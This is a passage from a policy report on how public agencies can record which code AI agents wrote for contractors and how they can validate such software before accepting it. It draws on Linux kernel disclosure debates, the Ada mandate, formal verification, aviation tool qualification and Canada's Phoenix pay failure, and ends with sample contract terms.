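Another maintainer, Brauner (2026), objected that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies and that most people outside the core group ignored the rule. He proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", which would still prompt reviewers to take extra care. Corbet prepared the change in July and noted that at least one maintainer had been deleting the tags. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the AI had done, such as design, coding or testing. The shorter tag was easier to write,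 but developers could no longer use it to trace a flaw to one model.

Few people used either version. Corbet counted tags on 706 changes in an early release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports tags on about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. One developer wrote on the kernel's mailing list that people could simply deny using AI because there was "no definite proof".

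With so few tags, a missing tag was weak evidence that AI had not been involved. Suppose AI had helped with half of the changes and contributors had truthfully tagged 10% of all changes. Of every 100 changes, 40 would then be untagged AI work and 50 would be human work. The chance that an untagged change involved AI would be 40 in 90, or 44%, only slightly below the 50% for a change picked at random.

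Linux maintainers decided at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026 to stop requiring contributors to declare AI-generated code, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, supported the decision. In July he had called the disclosure tag "useful already" for many changes, in a message that Jori Koolstra quoted. Laurent Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some contributors ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that contributors should understand their code, whichever tools they use.

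LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that the maintainers still want to know how people made their changes, but want this information in the cover letter, an email that accompanies a set of changes. Ryabitsev had argued for this in 2025. Reviewers can then decide how closely to read a change, but the information does not become part of the code's permanent history. LPAR, a critic of the decision, objects that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a serious defect.

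Kernel developers have also put more effort into checking the code itself. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that they now run several leading AI models on each proposed change to look for faults. A person must still sign off every change and take full responsibility for it. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to sign off changes because only a human can legally certify where the code came from.

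A public buyer has more power than the Linux kernel's maintainers. They accept changes from thousands of people who work at many companies and use their own tools, and they have no contract with most of them. The benefits contractor can choose its employees' tools, record their use automatically and discipline anyone who evades the system. It could also lose money if a record were false. Linux is therefore strong evidence against relying on voluntary, typed notes, but much weaker evidence against automatic records under a contract.

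### Rules in other open-source projects

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations for AI policies. They found 281, of which about 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15% banned it. Almost half required contributors to disclose AI use, and 5% explicitly made disclosure optional.

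Projects that require disclosure differ on where it should appear and what it should include. Most policies that specify a place require it in the description of the proposed change, and about a quarter require it in the commit message. Some require the agent's name, some a description of what it did, and a few the extent of its work. Some require an "Assisted-by" line, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that certain agents add by default. The systemd project, which makes software that starts and manages other programs on Linux, does not allow contributors to credit AI tools as authors, according to a message on the Linux kernel's mailing list. The rule is meant to make clear that a person owns the work, so it need not rule out disclosure.

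The benefits contractor cannot use these notes to compile a complete record of its open-source packages. The researchers found an AI policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, and they did not measure how many contributors complied. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files they tracked had changed since their creation, so a contractor could not expect the same kind of note from year to year.

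### What is a yes-or-no label worth?

A label that separates AI-written from human-written code becomes less useful as AI writes more of the code. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of changes is AI-written, an accurate label carries on average:

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

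This is 1 bit per change at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.29 bits at *p* = 0.95, because the agency could guess "yes" every time and nearly always be right.

Suppose researchers discover that one version of a coding model often leaves out permission checks, and that version wrote 800 of the 10,000 changes in the benefits system. A reviewer needs half an hour for each change. If the supplier recorded which model version wrote each change, the review would take 400 hours. Without that record, the reviewer might have to check all 10,000 changes, which would take 5,000 hours.

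| What the state has on record | Changes to check | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| A yes-or-no label, with 50% of changes AI-written | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| A yes-or-no label, with 95% of changes AI-written | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| The model version for each change | 800 | 400 |

If the record shows which AI version wrote each part of the code, the state can finish the search in 8% of the time it would need without a record. It can also alert other states that used the same version. The time saved depends on how many versions the contractor used. If one version had written the whole system, the record would not narrow the search, but the state would still learn at once that it was affected.

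The search should extend beyond those 800 changes, because another model may have copied the faulty pattern while editing nearby code, and a neighbouring version of the first model may have the same weakness. The contractor also needs to record the exact model version and the time, because a model company can update a hosted model without changing the name customers see.

A yes-or-no label can still help at the start of a purchase, when the state needs to know whether the contractor will use coding agents at all. But contractors may label every change as AI-written so that nobody can accuse them of hiding their use of AI, and the label would then no longer show which code AI wrote.

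### The Ada mandate

The US Defense Department once went much further and told suppliers which programming language to use. By the mid-1970s its systems used hundreds of languages and dialects, which made software expensive to maintain and difficult to hand from one contractor to another. The department sponsored a new language, Ada, designed to catch many mistakes before a program ran. In 1987 it made Ada the standard language for its custom software, and in 1990 Congress made Ada compulsory wherever it was cost-effective. Commercial products were exempt, and officials could grant waivers for other software.

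The policy had some success. Defence contractors wrote a large amount of weapons software in Ada, and one company that wrote its own products in both Ada and C reported fewer bugs and lower costs with Ada. That company also sold Ada tools, so it had an interest in the result. But most commercial programmers chose C and later C++, which had more tools and more trained users. Defence programmes that wanted to use those languages had a growing incentive to seek a waiver or get around the rule.

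In 1997 the National Research Council published a study of the policy, *Ada and Beyond*. Its committee thought Ada still gave the military an advantage in custom warfighting software, but found the mandate too broad and weakly enforced. It recommended keeping the requirement only for that software, and having officials review the choice of language as part of each programme's overall engineering plan. If the department would not pay to support Ada's tools and training, the committee advised dropping the requirement altogether. The department ended the mandate that April and left the choice of language to each programme.

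An AI disclosure rule would ask less of suppliers than a rule about languages, because they could keep their tools and would only have to record them. It would be harder to enforce, though, because an official could tell from a file whether it was in Ada but not whether an agent wrote it. The committee's advice to concentrate on custom software also suits disclosure, since an agency has most control over code that a supplier writes for it alone. A rule naming approved coding models would probably become outdated much faster than a rule about languages, because new versions appear every few months.

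The Pentagon has not yet written a comparable rule for AI. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's main process for buying software gives weak or no direction on tracing models, even when AI is part of the product.

### Trade secrets, small firms and unknown code

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Theodore Tso, a kernel developer whom Chehab (2026) quotes, pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are not yet public. A contractor's instructions to its agents may reveal methods a rival could copy. The instructions may also contain families' personal data or details of how the state detects fraud.

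The state can get most of the benefit without holding these secrets. The contractor could give an unreleased model a code name in the record and keep the real name in a sealed file. If someone later found a weakness in that model, the contractor would have to reveal its real name. The contractor could also keep the full logs and open the relevant part when the state investigated a particular fault. This works only if the contract forbids the contractor to delete the logs before then.

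The cost of recording which code AI wrote depends mainly on whether engineers or software do it. Filling in a 30-second form for each of 10,000 changes would take an engineer about 83 hours. A program can add the same information automatically, so the main expense is setting it up and storing the logs. A small company that uses several coding tools may struggle because each tool can have its own log format. States could help by agreeing on one short format and funding a free program that produces it.

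No contractor can reliably say whether a person or an AI wrote the code in most of its open-source packages. If a contract allowed only "human" or "AI", the contractor would have to guess. The contract should also allow "unknown", as CISA's guidance does for missing facts in a software bill of materials (SBOM). The contractor would still name each package and its version, so the state could check each one for flaws regardless of its author.

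The hardest problem to solve is that suppliers may under-report their use of AI. If a state charges suppliers for extra tests whenever they admit to using AI, a supplier can save money by not reporting it. The temptation is greater if the contract bans certain models. One remedy is to test all code to the same standard, so that a supplier gains nothing by claiming that a person wrote it. The contract could then penalise false or missing records instead of AI use.

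A state can also check for missing records. It could compare the contractor's records with its bills from AI companies, since a contractor that reports little AI-written code but pays for a lot of AI coding would need to explain the difference. It could also pick a few changes labelled as human and ask the named engineers to explain them. Neither check is conclusive, because a contractor's bills may cover several customers and a good engineer can explain code that an agent wrote. But the checks would make it harder for a whole team to leave AI out of its records unnoticed.

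Fuller records may also help the state protect its own rights. LPAR notes that under US Copyright Office guidance, people who claim copyright in a partly AI-generated work should identify what humans contributed. A state that owns its rules engine would find that difficult without a record of each change. The law is still unsettled, and the state may care more about being able to change the code than about stopping others from copying it.

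### What a contract could require now

For custom code, a contract can already require the contractor to record exactly which model version produced every change and who approved it. The contractor's systems should create these records automatically and attach a signed summary to each release. The contractor should keep the instructions given to the model and the full logs for as long as families can appeal against decisions, but hand them over only when the state is investigating a fault or checking the records. Existing tools can do all of this, although the contractor would have to connect them.

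The state should ask suppliers to record which code AI writes, and it should do so before any code is written. If it waits until delivery, some logs will be gone, and AI-code detectors will not be able to replace them. When the state takes over an older system, it can reasonably ask only for a record of new changes, with the existing code marked "unknown".

Commercial products call for a lighter requirement. A company that sells the same program to thousands of customers is unlikely to open its development history to one state, and the state would have trouble using the millions of entries in it. But the company could agree to keep a record of which model versions wrote its code and, when someone reports a weakness in a version, to tell customers within a fixed time whether their product contains affected code.

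## What validation could a public buyer demand before accepting the software?

A record of which model wrote each change helps an agency decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the software works. An agency can check that with acceptance tests, automated code analysis, attack testing, independent verification or formal proof, listed roughly in order of increasing strength and cost. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes verification as the new bottleneck now that code is cheap to produce. AI has made all five methods cheaper too, but people still have to decide what the software should do.

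### What 3,000 test cases can show

In an acceptance test, the agency runs the software on cases whose correct answers it already knows. For the benefits system, it could draw cases at random from real claims, ask experienced caseworkers to work out the right decision for each, and keep the cases secret from the contractor.

Suppose the system decides 3,000 of these cases without an error. The 3 ÷ *n* rule for judging an assessor's perfect record applies here too. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>, and the rule gives the error rate at which that chance is 5%:

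(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If an agency tests the software on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But if the state makes a million decisions a year, up to 1,000 of them could still be wrong. To bring that limit down to 10, the agency would need to test 300,000 cases without finding an error.

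At 20 minutes a case, caseworkers would spend 1,000 hours on the smaller test and 100,000 hours on the larger one. Software engineers call the difficulty of establishing correct answers the oracle problem. AI can invent and run millions of cases for very little money, but a model that also supplies the expected answers may make the same mistakes about the law as the coding agent. The agency can avoid part of the problem by testing how answers relate to each other. For example, a higher rent should never reduce a household's food assistance, and listing the children in a different order should not change the amount. A program can test both rules even if no one has worked out the correct amount for any household.

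The 0.1% limit is an average over all applicants, so the error rate in a small group could be much higher. If 1% of applicants have irregular income from self-employment, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. Even if the software decides all 30 correctly, the buyer can rule out only error rates above about 9.5% for that group. Testing another 300 cases from the group, with no errors, would lower the limit to about 1%.

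The agency also needs new cases for each attempt. If the system fails five cases and the contractor's agents repair it, a perfect score on the same 3,000 cases may show only that the agents fixed those five.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Random sampling works when future claims resemble past ones, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs. Suppose the system shows a stranger's record to anyone who types a minus sign before a case number. Honest applicants almost never do this, so the fault would probably not appear in 3,000 real claims, or even in three million. An attacker who finds the fault can exploit it every time. The agency therefore needs methods that search for weaknesses instead of sampling ordinary use.

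The cheapest validation a buyer could demand is automated code analysis, in which a program searches the code for dangerous patterns, including in parts the acceptance tests never run. It usually misses access rules the programmer left out, but it works the same way whoever wrote the code. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) applied the same set of checks to car software written by engineers and, in a preliminary experiment, to modules written by AI. Checking everything a module was supposed to do still depended on a complete specification.

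Fitting an analyser to a customer's software could be expensive, even though running one was already cheap. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that the makers of one commercial analyser struggled with their customers' build systems and many dialects of C. Donaldson thinks AI agents are very good at this sort of engineering.

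Attack testing goes further by trying to make the running system fail. Specialists may try to log in as someone else, or use fuzzing, which sends the program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. Donaldson moved from formal proof to fuzzing around 2014 because it found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code. But he warns that the number of bugs found depends on how reliable the program already was and on how good the testing is. A report with no findings may therefore mean that the software is good or that the testers are poor. The agency can check the testers by planting a few flaws in a test copy, as DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge, and seeing whether they find them.

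Fuzzing is best at finding crashes, so it can miss a program that shows one family's record to another without crashing. To catch that error, testers need written rules about who may see which records.

The programmer who blogs as kirancodes writes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that the cost of finding security bugs is "collapsing". This helps attackers as much as testers. If experts spent a week trying and failing to break into the system last year, and an attacker can now buy the same effort for a few dollars, the old result is much less reassuring. The agency should repeat the test with current tools.

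### Independent verification

In independent verification, a separate team gets the specification, the code and the contractor's records, and checks whether the system does what the law requires. The team reads the riskiest code, reruns the contractor's tests and looks for situations the contractor overlooked. The method can catch faults in the specification as well as in the program, but it depends on the team's skill and freedom to report bad news.

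AI has made one expensive form of this check much cheaper. The second team can write its own rules engine directly from the law, then compare the two engines on a million invented households. If each engine gets one household in a thousand wrong, and their mistakes don't overlap, they will disagree on about 2,000 households. Caseworkers could settle those in about 670 hours, whereas working out all million answers by hand would take more than 330,000.

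The comparison misses any mistake that both engines make. Coding models often fail at the same tasks, so the second team should use a different company's model and should not work from the contractor's summary of the law.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can rule out a fault for every possible input, including those an attacker would choose. Developers state a property precisely, such as "nobody can open a record without permission", and write a mathematical argument that the code always has it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

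Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for it. After they added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, according to Donaldson.

AI has cut this cost sharply. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days, including building their verification framework, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. They found 11 bugs in xv6. Whenever they changed its source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Software checked the 1.6 million lines of proof, so nobody had to read them.

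The $3,000 leaves out the time of two experts, who designed the overall plan and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), Yao still considered verified code too expensive for most production software. But contractors may not need special tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex produced better results than systems designed to write proofs.

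*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce a proof but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust one. A buyer has to know exactly what a proof covers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types certain commands, the xv6 operating system can display only certain responses. They did not prove that it will respond at all or that one program cannot read another's data, both of which would matter to a benefits agency.

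A proof also depends on the software and hardware the program runs on. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software the verified code needed to run. An agency should therefore pay for attack testing even when a system comes with proofs.

Some proofs establish nothing useful. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a system that turns AI-written code into properties for three verification tools to check. Early versions sometimes produced the property "true", which every program satisfies, so the developers added a check for empty properties. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of value than the number of theorems,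 because an agent can prove hundreds of facts that no buyer cares about.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* also tested how often AI gets verified code right without feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 made 30 attempts at three small control programs, and none passed all three tools the first time. When given the tools' error messages, the model typically succeeded in two rounds. The first-time result overstates the danger, because 11 attempts didn't compile and 10 others used a name that clashed with a reserved word. The tools also caught different kinds of fault, so passing one was not enough.

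A proof checker cannot detect that a specification is wrong. If officials wrongly specify Medicaid renewals by household, a contractor can still prove that its code meets the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the main difficulty to shift from writing proofs to defining the right specification, which he considers much easier than writing proofs. The agency could start with a few short properties, such as "the system never ends a person's coverage without checking that person's own eligibility". If officials had thought to include this property, it would have exposed the mistake that 29 states made.

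### How aviation treats its tools

Aircraft makers also rely on tools they can't fully inspect. Most follow DO-178C, a standard that a joint American and European committee published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show that aircraft software meets safety rules. DO-178C requires more work when a failure would be more serious. For the most critical software, developers must trace each requirement to code and tests, and measure whether the tests run all of the code.

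Under DO-178C, developers must sometimes qualify a tool, which means providing evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular job. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that they must do so if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into a running program, usually needs no qualification because developers test the program it produces. A tool that generates the most critical code from diagrams must meet 76 objectives if nobody checks the code against the diagrams. Most tools only check software and cannot change it, and these need to meet only 14.

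Under this rule, the benefits contractor could use any coding agent without qualifying it, as long as someone fully verified the code. Qualifying the agent instead would be very difficult. Olivier Charrier of the software company Wind River noted in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), slides for a June 2026 workshop, that AI gives probabilistic results, while qualification depends on predictable ones. Standards committees are working on the problem. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

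Full verification takes much of the time that agents save. If a careful reviewer reads 150 lines an hour, reading the benefits system's 500,000 lines once would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years for one person. If the agents then changed 5,000 lines a day, the contractor would need at least five full-time reviewers to keep up. Both figures exclude the time needed for testing.

If the contractor used an AI model as the reviewer, the same rule would require the contractor either to qualify that model or to verify its work independently, because the model could miss an error. A proof checker is a much better candidate for qualification because it is small and gives the same answer every time. Once the checker is qualified, the agent that finds the proof needs no qualification for the properties proved, although people still have to check everything else.

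Public agencies can adopt the principle that a tool nobody has qualified is acceptable only if someone verifies its output, without checking every website this thoroughly. They can spend more on verification where a failure would do more harm.

### Phoenix

Canada's Phoenix pay system failed after officials cut testing to meet a budget and a deadline. In 2009 the government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It hired IBM in 2011 to adapt a commercial payroll product. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

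In 2012, IBM told the department in charge of Phoenix that building it would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved only C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives responsible removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay, and decided not to test some others.

The auditors examined 111 of the 984 functions the department had planned. Thirty were missing when employees began using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests, and nobody had retested those. The department had also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a trial in one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

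Two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner also warned the executives that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider these findings. A second firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, although its own review contained serious concerns. The executives had authority over the second firm's reviewers and had approved their questions and interviewees, all of whom worked on the project.

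Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 that April. By June 2017, its outstanding overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million. On one payday that the auditors examined, about half of the employees had an error in their pay.

Poor testing was only one cause. The government had also cut the number of pay advisers by more than half in the departments whose payroll it centralised, and many of the new advisers lacked experience. More tests alone would not have solved the problem, because the executives knew about serious faults and launched anyway. An official later told a parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, "We know that cost and timelines were prioritized." Testing protects the public only if someone with no stake in the launch date can stop the launch when a test fails. Human developers wrote the software, so the case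 is not evidence about AI.

### Who writes the specification and the tests?

The agency should write the specification together with caseworkers, benefits lawyers and past applicants. In Canada, auditors sampled the client departments of the Phoenix pay system and found that the department building it had never given them a complete list of functions to review. Staff who took part in the final tests said the criteria for passing were unclear.

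AI can draft a specification and list clauses that seem ambiguous, but officials have to decide what those clauses mean. Under the *Spearin* rule, the government is generally responsible for faults in a design it prescribes, so officials should specify results and worked examples rather than the method.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests turning a principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause that the buyer can test. The method was developed for AI systems and has not yet been tested in real purchases, but it suits ordinary software too. For the benefits system, the principle might be that nobody loses coverage because of a relative's circumstances. The requirement would be to check each person separately. Under the clause, the buyer would run 50 test households through the system, each with parents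 who no longer qualify and children who still do, and reject the system if any of the children lost coverage.

Coding agents can write tests for their own code, and these catch many errors. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes AgentCoder, in which one agent writes the program, another designs the tests and a third runs them. This division helps, but all three may still work from the same mistaken summary of the law. The agency should base acceptance on tests that someone else writes directly from the law.

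The agency should also choose and pay the testers, because testers paid by the supplier have reason to be lenient. The testers should report to an official who isn't responsible for the launch date. A small agency may be unable to hire its own testers, but states could share a team for the parts of Medicaid that follow the same federal rules.

### Updates, commercial products and small suppliers

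A test result applies only to the version tested. The contractor can rerun all the automated tests overnight after each change, and their expected answers stay valid until the law changes. Expert review is too slow to repeat after every change. In aviation, the FAA expects developers to analyse what a change could affect and then verify those parts again. The benefits agency could require new expert review whenever a change affects eligibility or access to records. It should not let the coding agent alone decide which tests to skip, because an agent that is wrong about what its change does may also be wrong about what the change affects.

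Proofs need maintenance too. Donaldson reports that at Amazon Web Services, small and apparently unrelated edits have made previously verified code fail verification, which delayed some releases. AI agents can probably do much of this repair work, as they did for xv6.

If the agency can't see a commercial product's source code, it can still run acceptance tests and, if the licence allows, attack a test copy. It can also ask the supplier for the full results of independent tests, including what the testers could not examine. A supplier could in principle provide a proof about the compiled program, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6, so that the buyer would not have to trust the compiler. But the proof would reveal much about how the program works, and few suppliers are likely to offer one.

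The full set of checks could shut out small suppliers. If the checks cost $300,000, they would take up 1.25% of a $24 million contract but 60% of a $500,000 one. Agencies can reduce the burden by paying for the checks themselves, publishing practice cases and requiring the expensive methods only where a failure could do serious harm.

### Sample contract terms

The following terms use three levels of risk. A fault in low-risk software, such as a page listing office hours, causes inconvenience. A fault in medium-risk software could expose personal data or delay a service. A fault in high-risk software, such as the rules engine, could injure people or wrongly deny them money or care.

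| Contract term | Risk level | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The system must pass secret test cases that the agency has written: 60 at low risk, 300 at medium and 3,000 at high, plus 300 for each small group the agency names | All | Agency staff may lack the time to work out the answers, or get them wrong |
| The contractor must run agreed analysis tools on every release and explain each serious warning it leaves open | All | Contractors may rewrite code just to silence the tool, or send explanations that nobody reads |
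| Testers chosen by the agency must attack the system before launch, every year, and after changes to logins or access rules | Medium and high | A clean report covers only what those testers tried, and officials may take it as proof of security |
| A team that the agency chooses and pays must check the code against the law and may see all the code and records | High | The team repeats work the agency has already paid for, and may delay changes that the law requires by a fixed date |
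| The contractor must provide machine-checked proofs of a few properties that the agency has written | High | Few officials can judge such properties, and the money might expose more faults if the agency spent it on tests |
| The contractor must rerun all automated tests after every change, and the agency must approve changes to eligibility or access rules | Medium and high | Waiting for tests and approval could leave a known security hole open |
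| The old system must run in parallel for three months, and an official outside the project must approve the launch | High | Running two systems is expensive, and families suffer from any delay if the old one makes more mistakes |

The objection about staff time is serious, but an agency that can't work out 300 correct answers has no way to know whether any system is right. When its caseworkers disagree about an answer, they have probably found an unclear rule that a coding agent would otherwise have interpreted by itself. For urgent security patches, the contract could allow the contractor to install the patch first and finish the tests within two days.

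No published comparison shows whether a dollar spent on formal proof prevents more wrong benefits decisions than a dollar spent on testing. An agency with a limited budget should probably pay for the test cases, attack testing and independent team first, then try proof on one or two properties of the rules engine.

Delay can also do harm, especially if the old system is already cutting off people who qualify. The agency can reduce delay by listing in the contract which failures would block a launch and which the contractor may fix afterwards. It can also start with one or two counties, where caseworkers can check every decision by hand before the new system ends anyone's coverage.
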